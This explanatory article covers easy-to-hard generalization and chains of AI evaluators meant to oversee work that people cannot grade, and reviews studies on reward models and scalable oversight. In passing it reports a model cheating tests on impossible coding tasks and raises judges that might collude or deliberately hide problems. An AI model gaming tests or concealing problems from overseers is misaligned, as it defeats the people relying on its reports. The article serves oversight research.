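# Easy-to-hard generalization as an anchor for chains of AI evaluators

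## Checking AI work when people cannot judge the answers

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well an AI model does on hard problems after being supervised only on easy ones. It matters for AI oversight because people can still grade easy work reliably, but AI systems now produce proofs, programs and research that few people can grade confidently. One proposal is a chain of evaluators. People check and approve a somewhat stronger AI evaluator using work that both can judge, that evaluator does the same for a stronger one, and the last evaluator grades the work that no person can.

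### Evaluators and ground truth

An evaluator is a person or model that judges whether a piece of work is correct or good. Developers need evaluators for both training and testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers evaluate the finished assistant's work to find out how good it is and decide whether to release it. If the evaluators judge badly, the assistant learns the wrong behaviour in training and testing fails to reveal it.

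To check an evaluator, people compare its verdicts with ground truth, the correct verdict on each item, established independently of the evaluators being compared. Arithmetic problems have answer keys, and a program can check a proof in a formal language line by line. For most other work there is only expert opinion, which becomes expensive and then unreliable as the work gets harder. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point to specialised physics questions with objective answers that people who have a physics PhD, or are studying for one, can get wrong as often as 40% of the time.

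Even an answer key can't check all of a model's work. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a theorem may have no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) observe in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers alone still write invalid proofs, and often accept other invalid proofs as sound even when the flaws are obvious.

Research mathematics gives a fair idea of how hard it is to establish ground truth. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians called First Proof published ten problems that they had solved in their own unreleased work, and invited anyone to try AI systems on them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first believed its proof for the second problem was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians'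 analysis. Several more of its proofs were still under review. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, experts also disagreed about whether one proof from Google DeepMind's system was correct, and in the organisers' own trials AI models gave confident proofs of every problem, of which two were correct. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) describes a second round in June, for which the organisers had 30 mathematicians vet four AI systems' answers to ten new problems that had also already been solved.

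Having no reliable answers to check against is a worse problem than having too few graders. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a new AI system. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. Scores can therefore rise without the work improving. Hard tasks also seem to bring out worse behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. That cheating can be counted because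 the tasks are known to be impossible. In real use, with no correct labels to compare against, failures "could happen silently", as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) puts it.

People will not be able to keep checking AI work indefinitely just by putting in more effort. In a 2023 talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, used a simple graph to argue that AI can take on harder tasks as it improves, while the difficulty of the tasks that unaided people can reliably evaluate stays about the same.

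### A chain of three evaluators

Suppose a mathematician can mark short proofs reliably, makes too many mistakes on medium ones, and cannot judge long ones. She wants to know whether the long proofs are correct.

She and model A first mark the same batch of short proofs. Their verdicts match on almost every proof, so she trusts A to mark medium-length proofs as well. A and a stronger model B then mark the same batch of medium-length proofs. Their verdicts also match, so B marks the long proofs, which neither she nor A can judge reliably.

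An anchor set is the set of items that both the trusted and the stronger evaluator can judge, and on which someone compares the two. Here the mathematician and A have the short proofs as their anchor set, and A and B have the medium proofs. A link is one step in which we use a trusted evaluator to justify trusting a stronger one, and a chain is a sequence of links. An item is easy if the trusted evaluator can judge it reliably and hard if it cannot, so a medium proof is hard for the mathematician and hopefully easy for A.

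At each link, an evaluator is tested on proofs of one length and assumed to stay accurate on longer ones. The mathematician tested A on short proofs, then used A's verdicts on medium proofs as the standard for testing B, which went on to judge long proofs. She could test B on short proofs herself, and probably should, but short proofs differ even more than medium ones from the long proofs B has to judge.

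The distance matters because long proofs can go wrong in ways that short proofs cannot. The typical error in a short proof might be a bad algebraic step, while in a long proof it might be using a lemma from page 12 on page 80, where one of its conditions no longer holds. An evaluator could catch every algebraic error and still miss the misused lemma, and no number of short proofs in the anchor set would reveal that weakness.

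### Easy-to-hard is not weak-to-strong

Two research programmes study supervision that is inadequate for the task, and people often conflate them. They differ in what is wrong with the labels (the verdicts or answers the model learns from).

In easy-to-hard generalization, the labels are correct but cover only the easy items. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) studied this with competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The models received worked solutions and answers for levels 1 to 3, but only the questions for levels 4 and 5. Hase and colleagues used the same kind of split on school and college questions, and found that models shown only easy examples often did nearly as well on the hard questions as models shown hard ones.

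In weak-to-strong generalization, the labels cover the items that matter, but many are wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included, and compared it with a copy of the large model trained on correct labels. The large model trained on the small model's labels almost always outperformed the small model, but usually performed much worse than the copy. The small model stands in for people, who will one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do.

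Training on weak labels and training on clean, easy labels fail in different ways. A student trained on weak labels may learn to predict its teacher's answers, including the errors. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. When the gap between teacher and student was large, accuracy on the true answers often rose early in training and then fell as the student fitted the teacher's mistakes. Clean, easy labels contain few mistakes to copy, but the student may learn a rule that works on everything in the training set and fails on some harder problems.

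Every link in the chain is meant to be easy-to-hard, and the mathematician's link to A is. A's link to B is easy-to-hard only if A is reliable on medium proofs. If A is unreliable there, its verdicts are flawed labels on the items that matter, and the chain becomes weak-to-strong at its second step. This could go unnoticed, because detecting it requires ground truth on medium proofs. Both sets of experiments also differ from the chain in that they use labels to train a model, whereas a link can use verdicts solely to measure one. Evidence that training on easy items works is therefore encouraging for the chain, but it does not show that measurements on easy items carry over to harder ones.

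### Where the proposal comes from

Burns and colleagues call bootstrapping a long-standing idea in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, and cite the researcher Paul Christiano among others. In 2014, Christiano considered an agent that picks whichever action its overseer would rate most highly, which works best with a very clever overseer. He argued that such overseers could be developed in steps. A weak agent, given a long time to think, can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee the next, until the limit is technology rather than the overseer's ability. In practice, a person rating a proposed action could consult the agent for help, and a model could learn to predict the ratings from a sample so that the person need not rate every action.

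Leike and colleagues turned this into a training plan, recursive reward modelling, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). People train a first agent, A₁, on tasks that they can evaluate alone. Each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps them evaluate the next agent, Aₖ. For instance, a person judging an agent that writes fantasy novels would use a helper that summarises the plot, follows the characters' development and checks the grammar, each of which is a narrower job than writing the book. The plan depends on evaluation being easier than production, and on the helper's task being simpler than the task of the agent it helps to judge. The argument that the whole hierarchy is aligned resembles a proof by induction if errors stay bounded from one step to the next, but the paper leaves open whether they do.

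This plan keeps a person involved throughout, which makes it more cautious than the chain of proof-markers alone. But the person does less of the work at each level and has to rely more on trust. In his 2023 talk, Leike described a ladder of tasks in which people judge each level with the help of an assistant trained on the level below. He conceded that it soon becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant, because it is doing things that nobody can check directly.

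By 2025 the idea was part of Google DeepMind's safety strategy. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that developers use the previous, already aligned generation of AI to judge a new system while they align it. An aligned judge should assess the new system as honestly and as well as it can, without colluding with it. According to the paper, this bootstrapping suits efforts to prevent misalignment but does not carry over easily to safeguards meant to contain a system that turns out misaligned anyway, because those safeguards have to allow for a judge that deliberately fails to report problems.

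A sharper objection raised in discussions of the strategy was that no fully aligned model exists, so a successor would be at most as well aligned as its judge, and probably somewhat less. The reply was that alignment could either improve or decline, since a more capable model is also better at finding situations in which a system would misbehave, and developers could then train the next model on a wider range of cases. Neither side had measurements. Alignment could improve this way from one generation to the next, but only if someone can recognise the misbehaviour the model finds, which again requires a reliable evaluator.

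In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) named the general scheme nested scalable oversight. Trusted models oversee stronger untrusted ones, which become the trusted models of the next step. Bowkis and colleagues describe how current plans to automate safety research use this scheme. Agent 0 supplies the evidence that Agent 1 is not covertly pursuing its own goals, and Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2. The hope is that each agent can do this if the gap in ability at each step is small enough. They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if every agent is honest, because of mistakes that neither people nor agents catch.

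Something close to one link in such a chain is already in use. At the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians score AI-written proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a model, the verifier, to give the same scores. A verifier can give the right score while citing faults that don't exist, so the mathematicians also graded its critiques, and a second model learned to check whether the reported faults were real. The system could then label new proofs itself. It critiqued each proof many times and gave a low score when enough of the critiques were confirmed. It gave full marks when it found no genuine fault, and proofs with an unclear result were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Spot checks found that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, and experts marking the finished model's best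 proofs gave it 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition.

Those checks were possible because experts can still mark competition proofs. The chain is meant for work that experts can no longer mark. Bowkis and colleagues note that nobody can measure generalization directly on such work, and Leike, in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, calls relying on it a "leap of faith". Whether the leap is reasonable depends on whether, and how strongly, an evaluator's reliability on easy items is evidence of its reliability on hard ones. Experiments can at least partly answer that question.

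## How models trained on easy items perform on hard ones

The most often cited evidence for easy-to-hard generalization comes from Hase and colleagues, who found that easy training questions usually improved a language model's accuracy on hard questions at least 70% as much as hard training questions did. In a larger experiment, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that training mostly helped with questions about as difficult as the training questions. The two teams measured both difficulty and success differently, which explains much of the disagreement. The choice of measure also matters for a chain of evaluators, where "easy" has a particular meaning that neither team's measure quite matches.

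### How much of the gain easy questions deliver

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC contains American school science questions for grades 3 to 8, roughly ages 8 to 14. They took the high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems.

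The researchers sorted each dataset's questions by as many of seven difficulty measures as its data allowed. Six reflect what people find hard: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering up to evaluating), question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh depends on how much probability four smaller models gave to the correct answer. Accuracy fell on harder questions by almost every measure, so the measures seem to capture real differences in difficulty, but they correlated only weakly with one another. For each measure, the researchers then compared the easy and hard ends of the range. On ARC, for instance, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard, while on GSM8K, problems with two or three steps counted as easy and those with six or more as hard.

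The team supervised models in three ways. In-context learning puts eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to pick out the right answer from the model's internal activations. QLoRA trains a small set of added weights. The probe and QLoRA each used 160 examples. Most of the reported results are for Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta.

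To score the transfer, they defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from hard training data that easy training data also delivers:

SGR = (easy − zero-shot) / (hard − zero-shot)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" are the model's accuracy after supervision on easy and hard data, respectively, and "zero-shot" is its accuracy with no examples. Suppose a model scores 40% zero-shot, 54% after easy supervision and 60% after hard supervision. Hard data added 20 points and easy data added 14, so the SGR is 14/20, or 70%.

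With in-context learning, SGR was between 96% and 100% on ARC, depending on the measure of difficulty. It was 97% when models saw high-school examples and were tested on college questions, 79% on GSM8K and 72% on StrategyQA. On ARC, switching from easy to hard examples changed accuracy on the hard questions by less than a percentage point. Model size also made little difference, since SGR on the college questions was near 100% for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

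To test whether the examples merely showed the model what an answer should look like, Hase and colleagues replaced them with trivial questions in the same format, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. Accuracy on hard questions still depended on which examples the model saw, so format was not the whole explanation. The researchers think that easy examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has.

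Easy data can be the better choice because it is cheaper and its labels contain fewer mistakes. In a simulation on the MMLU questions, the team corrupted the hard labels twice as often as the easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on hard data. Those error rates are plausible for specialist subjects.

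### When the supervision gap is small

SGR is a ratio, so it becomes erratic when its denominator, the gain from training on hard data, is small. If zero-shot accuracy is 58%, training on hard data raises it to 60%, and training on easy data raises it to 59.4%, the SGR is again 70%. If accuracy after training on easy data were one point higher, the SGR would be 120%, and if it were one point lower, the SGR would be 20%. One point is about six questions on a test of about 600, the number of college questions in the MMLU set. In the earlier example, where the gain from hard data was 20 points, the same six questions would have moved the SGR by only five percentage points.

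The published margins of error reflect this problem. The 95% interval is plus or minus 59 percentage points for the 97% on college questions, and plus or minus 93 for the 72% on StrategyQA. The StrategyQA result is not distinguishable from zero at the 5% level, although Hase and colleagues describe their main results as statistically significant. The ARC result by school grade is much more precise, at 96% plus or minus 10. The MMLU and StrategyQA estimates also become much more precise when the test includes questions of every difficulty, but then they no longer measure performance on hard questions alone.

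SGR also doesn't measure how accurate the model is. A model that scores 50% zero-shot, 52% after easy training and 52% after hard training has a perfect SGR but still gets nearly half the questions wrong. That may be fine for someone deciding what data to collect, since hard data would not have helped more. But a chain of evaluators needs correct verdicts, so accuracy matters more than SGR in that setting.

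The team also widened the difficulty gap between the training and test items by supervising the model with ARC questions and keeping the college questions as the test. With in-context learning, 8th-grade questions gave an SGR of 74% and 3rd-grade questions gave 57%. High-school examples had given 97%, but part of the drop from that figure may come from switching datasets. The comparison between 8th-grade and 3rd-grade questions does not involve a change of dataset, because both sets come from ARC.

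The drop from 74% to 57% probably reflects only a small difference in accuracy. Across all the high-school and college questions, ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama 2's accuracy from 48% to 57%. If the gain on college questions alone was also about nine points, then going from 8th-grade to 3rd-grade examples lowered accuracy by about a point and a half. The 3rd-grade examples were thus still surprisingly useful for college questions. But they did help less than the 8th-grade ones, as one would fear, and the test covered only questions with known answers. Hase and colleagues also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions, with answers, during their original training.

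### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ideas of difficulty were obscuring the results, so they measured difficulty by which questions language models get wrong. They used answers from a public leaderboard to six sets of questions, each answered by between 4,354 and 5,870 models. Two of the sets, ARC and GSM8K, were also in the earlier study.

They turned these answers into difficulty scores with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that dates from 1960. The share of test-takers who get a question right is a crude measure of its difficulty, because it depends on who took the test. The Rasch model estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together, on one scale. If model j has ability θⱼ and question i has difficulty βᵢ, then

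P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

The chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% when it is two units higher, and 27% when it is one unit lower. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the recorded answers.

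The order of the questions barely changed when the team refitted the ranking using a random quarter of the models. Newer models not used in the fit also did worse on the questions ranked harder. Wrong answer keys could make a question look hard, but a manual check of the hardest GSM8K questions found that fewer than 4% had a wrong label.

The team sorted each dataset by difficulty and split it into ten equal bins. They fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They tested each model on the other nine bins and recorded how much its accuracy differed from its zero-shot accuracy.

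Models improved most on bins close in difficulty to the one they were trained on. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a model trained on the easiest tenth improved on neighbouring easy bins, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upwards. When the training and test bins were far apart, training often lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level. This happened both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at easy ones.

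Not every dataset followed the pattern. On ARC, training on any one difficulty bin had almost no effect on performance in the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between bins and the Llama models hardly any. Kordi and colleagues conclude that neither easy nor hard data alone gives consistent improvement across the range of difficulty, and that earlier work, including Hase and colleagues', may have overestimated the transfer.

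### Why the two studies disagree

Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to their measure of difficulty, their finer bins and their wider range of tasks. If questions that people find easy span the whole range of difficulty for models, a human-easy training set already contains plenty that models find hard, so good results on human-hard questions would be less surprising. This can't be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and SGR stayed high.

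The number of bins probably matters at least as much. With the model-based measure, Hase and colleagues put the cutoffs for easy and hard at the 30th and 70th percentiles of the range, so each group was broad. A model trained on only a tenth of the questions sees much less variety, and the furthest test bin is further away in difficulty. The studies agree more than their titles suggest, since both found that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grows.

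The choice of starting model also makes a large difference. Llama 2 70B was a base model, trained to continue text rather than answer questions. On GSM8K it solved 5% of the problems when told to think step by step, and 56% after seeing eight worked examples. When a model starts that low, almost any sensible example helps it, so much of the gain will be the same whether the examples are easy or hard. Kordi and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, which had already learned to answer questions, so both kinds of data had less to add.

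The two measures can therefore support opposite conclusions from the same scores. If a model scores 80% zero-shot and 81% after training on either easy or hard data, its SGR of 100% suggests perfect transfer, while its one-point gain over zero-shot suggests almost none. The flat results on ARC could be an example. We can learn little about easy data from a small gain in a distant bin unless we know how much hard data would have helped there. Kordi and colleagues do not report scores for training and testing in the same bin, because each bin has only one set of questions.

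Losses are harder to explain away, because a fall below zero-shot performance is a bad result by either score. Some of the harm may come from the training rather than the difficulty gap. Fine-tuning changed every weight in the model over five passes through a training set that sometimes had little more than a hundred questions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, training on the dataset's own answers or solutions made every model much worse than zero-shot, and the team had to replace many of the solutions with ones the models had written. It would be useful to repeat the ten-bin experiment with in-context learning, which changes no weights, and with a base model.

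### Easy for people and easy for models

The most important finding for a chain may be that human and model difficulty have little in common. Kordi and colleagues compared their difficulty scores with school grade, expert ratings, length and number of reasoning steps. Most of the rank correlations were below 0.3, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH, and the correlation with answer length was 0.56 on MATH but −0.28 on MMLU-Pro.

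One 3rd-grade question asks what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. It ranked in the hardest tenth of ARC, and two of the larger models on the leaderboard got it wrong. An 8th-grade question about the drawbacks of damming a river ranked in the easiest tenth.

These correlations were measured within single datasets, and they look weaker than they would over a wider range of difficulty. ARC covers only six school grades, and the team used only the hardest of the five levels of MATH. Questions ranging from primary school to research mathematics would presumably show stronger correlations, and Hase and colleagues found that models do worse, on average, on what people find harder. But school grade is still a poor predictor of whether a model will get a particular question right.

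In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, people and models both did worse on questions that depended on a threshold distance than on questions about relative position, such as which object is closer. People's accuracy fell from 87% on relative position to 71% on threshold distance, while that of GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, fell only from 94% to 86%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

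At the first link of a chain the trusted evaluator is a person, so what counts as easy depends on human difficulty. Because human difficulty correlates only weakly with model difficulty, the short proofs that our mathematician can mark will include some that model A finds hard, so they can reveal more of A's weaknesses than their length suggests. The weak correlation also makes it harder to extrapolate. If A's accuracy does not fall steadily as proofs get harder for people, then constant accuracy on the proofs she can check is weak evidence about its accuracy on the ones she can't.

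At the second link the trusted evaluator is A, and "easy" means easy for a model, which is much closer to the kind of difficulty Kordi and colleagues measured, where transfer was short-range. Their scores drew on thousands of models, whereas difficulty ratings from a single model such as A are noisy. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes a test of 15 models on 2,365 ARC questions, using 32 versions of the prompt that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of examples. The reliability of question difficulty measured from one model with one version of the prompt was at most 0.65, where 1 means no noise. Anyone sorting proofs into those that A can judge and those it can't should therefore test A on each proof several times, using different versions of the prompt.

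### Strong models that fail easy items

The chain also assumes that a stronger evaluator can do what a weaker one can. This is mostly true, but strong models still make mistakes that almost no person would. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

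The questions come in families of four close variants. The team built each family from a seed question that at least one of five models had answered incorrectly in at least one of four attempts, and that an ordinary person would find absurd to get wrong. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family when the team counted the best of several attempts. When the team counted only families that a model got right consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants, the same five averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the difference between these two scores ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

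The best models therefore had the ability but did not always use it. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on text. Because the team picked questions that models had failed, the results don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions. They do show that one correct answer is poor evidence of reliability, even on a trivial item. In a chain of evaluators, this suggests giving the stronger evaluator each anchor item several times, in slightly different forms, and counting the item as passed only if the verdict is right every time.

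Sometimes the ability seems to be missing. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops or separate regions, on which three people averaged 96%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 (about 11%). Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. Models have since improved, and the puzzles don't involve marking proofs. But nobody would have guessed this result from Fable 5's coding scores, and a chain that checked its evaluators only on hard items would miss such gaps. People can find these gaps because they can check the answers themselves.

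### Reinforcement learning on easy and hard problems

In the experiments of Hase and Kordi, models learned from correct answers, but much recent training uses reinforcement learning instead. The model tries a problem many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Training on easy problems can fail here for a different reason, which is that the model has nothing left to learn from them.

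Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, measured the difficulty of each GSM8K problem by how often a model solved it before training. They then trained the model on the easiest, middle or hardest tenth of the problems, or on a random tenth. The table gives the percentage-point gain in accuracy on the ordinary GSM8K test.

| Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
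| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 |

Training Qwen3-4B on the easiest problems produced about a tenth of the gain that training it on the hardest ones did. For Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much worse at GSM8K, the figure was about nine tenths.

The explanation is the training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts each problem several times, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing. With the easiest problems, Qwen3-4B's attempts differed in outcome on only 4% of training steps, compared with 34% for the hardest. Llama's differed on 21% even with the easiest problems, because it still got some of them wrong.

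Pikus and colleagues also tested whether the training carried over to much harder problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Qwen3-4B solved 40% of them after training on the hardest tenth of the training problems. It solved 33% both after training on the easiest tenth and with no training. The test had only 15 problems, so the two scores differ by one problem.

This result is less bad for easy supervision than it first appears, because GSM8K consists of school arithmetic and a competent adult can check every answer in it. The "hard" problems were hard only for the model. Overseers can therefore pick the problems that the model fails from among those that people can check. This is possible because human and model difficulty differ so much.

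Problems can also be too hard for training that compares each attempt with the average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites hard problems in simpler forms so that the model sometimes succeeds and can learn. Up to 18.9% of the hard problems became solvable during training, compared with 1% to 4% for earlier methods.

Other experiments do find that reinforcement learning on easy problems helps with harder ones of the same kind. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models learned procedures such as planning on small cases and were then tested on larger ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on solutions improved results on the larger cases, and GRPO improved them most. But when the researchers presented the same procedures in a different form, the benefit was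 close to zero or negative. This is a concern for chains of evaluators, because the work people can't check may differ from the work they can check in form as well as difficulty.

Models can sometimes learn to solve much harder problems by training on their own labels, if the difficulty rises in small steps. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the last digit first. The model then answered 17-digit problems, and the team trained it on those answers. They repeated this one digit at a time, without supplying any more correct answers, until the model could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly. The same approach took a model from copying strings of 10 digits to copying more than 120.

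Addition is an unusually favourable case because the same procedure works at every length. On multiplication and on finding the shortest path through a maze, the approach failed at first because the model's mistakes entered its next round of training data, caused more mistakes, and accumulated. Lee and colleagues fixed this with two simple filters, one based on the length of the model's answers and the other on majority voting. The filters act as crude evaluators, selecting which answers to accept at a level of difficulty where no trusted labels exist. Training a better evaluator on easy problems may be more promising than training a better problem-solver on them, since Sun and colleagues found that reward models trained on easy mathematics could still guide training on hard mathematics.

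## Evaluators trained on easy items and used on hard ones

A chain of evaluators needs models that can judge solutions to problems harder than those the trusted evaluator can check, even if the models can't solve those problems themselves. The best-known evidence that evaluators trained on easy problems can do this comes from Sun and colleagues, whose evaluators helped models choose better answers to harder math and programming problems. But direct measurements of evaluators' verdicts show that evaluators reject more correct solutions as problems get harder and miss many of the errors that strong models make.

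### Early tests of reward models

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to pick which of two responses better followed an instruction, then tested them on instructions of a different kind. Of the 69 such changes they tried, six went from easy to hard, where "hard" meant that fewer English speakers could judge the responses. Most of the results are for LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

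Many of the reward models did well. One trained on easy Raven's matrices, a type of pattern puzzle, chose the correct answer on much harder ones 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another, trained on Python programming, scored 84% on questions about American history.

That second result is suspiciously good, since learning Python doesn't teach history. The team therefore built tests in which following the instruction meant choosing a response that looked unlike ordinary internet text. In one, the prompt included an offer of $100 to disobey, and a reward model trained on mathematics picked the obedient response only 46% of the time. In another, the instruction was to give a wrong answer, and a reward model trained on code picked one 42% of the time.

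The reward models' choices were close to those of a much simpler rule, which picks whichever response is more predictable to the original language model. They agreed with that rule on 70% of the test items and with the correct answer on 66%. The rule often works because there are many ways to be wrong, and wrong answers are harder to predict. But when trained on easy code and tested on hard code, the reward model did slightly worse than the rule alone. Larger models did better when the subject changed, but not on the trick tests.

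These models are old, but the problem still matters for a chain. An evaluator can be accurate on both easy and hard items because of a shortcut that works on both, and then fail where the shortcut stops working. A few examples of the new kind sometimes helped a lot, and for some of the changes, replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples from the test's category completely changed the result. A few hard items with expert verdicts, though expensive, might therefore be worth collecting wherever experts can still judge them.

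### Training on levels 1 to 3 and judging levels 4 and 5

Sun and colleagues started with the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics. They trained solvers and three kinds of reward model on the competition problems from levels 1 to 3.

An outcome reward model learns from whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from whether each step is right. A third kind learns from both sets of labels. People labeled the steps in one dataset, PRM800K. In another, an automatic procedure labeled them by estimating how likely each step is to lead to the right answer.

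The team then had a solver attempt each test problem many times and used the reward model to choose among the attempts. Best-of-n selects the attempt with the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the attempts that reach the same answer and selects the answer with the highest total.

One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The correct answer is 10 metres, which 99 of the solver's attempts gave, but 139 mixed up hours and seconds and gave 36. A majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. The reward model scored the faulty solutions much lower, so 10 metres had a total score of 23.7, against 11.3 for 36 metres.

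Weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and by more on levels 4 and 5 than on levels 1 to 3. Part of that difference may arise because the majority is already right on most easy problems, which leaves less room for improvement. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the 34B solver reached 52.5% on MATH500, a standard 500-problem test covering all five levels. Majority voting over 256 attempts had given solvers of that size at most 46%. The 7B evaluator also improved the 34B solver's results, which is encouraging for a chain in which the evaluator may be weaker than the model it judges.

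The evaluators may have transferred to hard problems because they learned to check steps. The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its predictions agreed more closely with the process reward model's than with those labels. In a separate test, however, it judged only 64.3% of steps correctly, compared with 80.4% for the process model. If hard problems are mostly longer sequences of familiar steps, an evaluator that checks steps should be able to judge them. It could still miss the misused lemma in our mathematician's long proof, because the step that uses the lemma looks fine on its own. The combined reward model generalized best in algebra and precalculus and worst in counting and probability.

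Sun and colleagues repeated the re-ranking experiment on APPS, a set of programming problems at introductory, interview and competition level. They trained both the solver and an outcome reward model on introductory problems only. The table shows the percentage of problems that Code Llama 34B solved, counting only programs that passed every test.

| | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
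| One attempt | 21.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Evaluator's choice from 16 attempts | 30.0 | 10.7 | 3.0 |
| Perfect choice from 16 attempts | 44.0 | 18.3 | 8.0 |

On introductory problems, the evaluator added 9 of the 23 percentage points that a perfect evaluator would have added. On interview problems it added about 7 of 15, so by this measure it did no worse on the harder problems. The comparison is rough because the bottom row probably comes from a separate batch of attempts, and the competition result amounts to three problems out of 100.

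### Using the evaluator to train the solver

Sun and colleagues also used process reward models in reinforcement learning, comparing methods that included proximal policy optimization (PPO) and iterative direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO scores new solutions continually as the solver changes. Iterative DPO repeatedly collects pairs of better and worse solutions and trains the solver to prefer the better ones. The table shows the 7B solver's accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, for the more successful of the two training datasets.

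| Method | Training questions | Source of reward | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| PPO | Easy | Easy answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| PPO | All | Easy answers and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Easy | Easy answers and evaluator | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Iterative DPO | All | Easy answers and evaluator | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
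| Iterative DPO | All | All answers and evaluator | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.2 |

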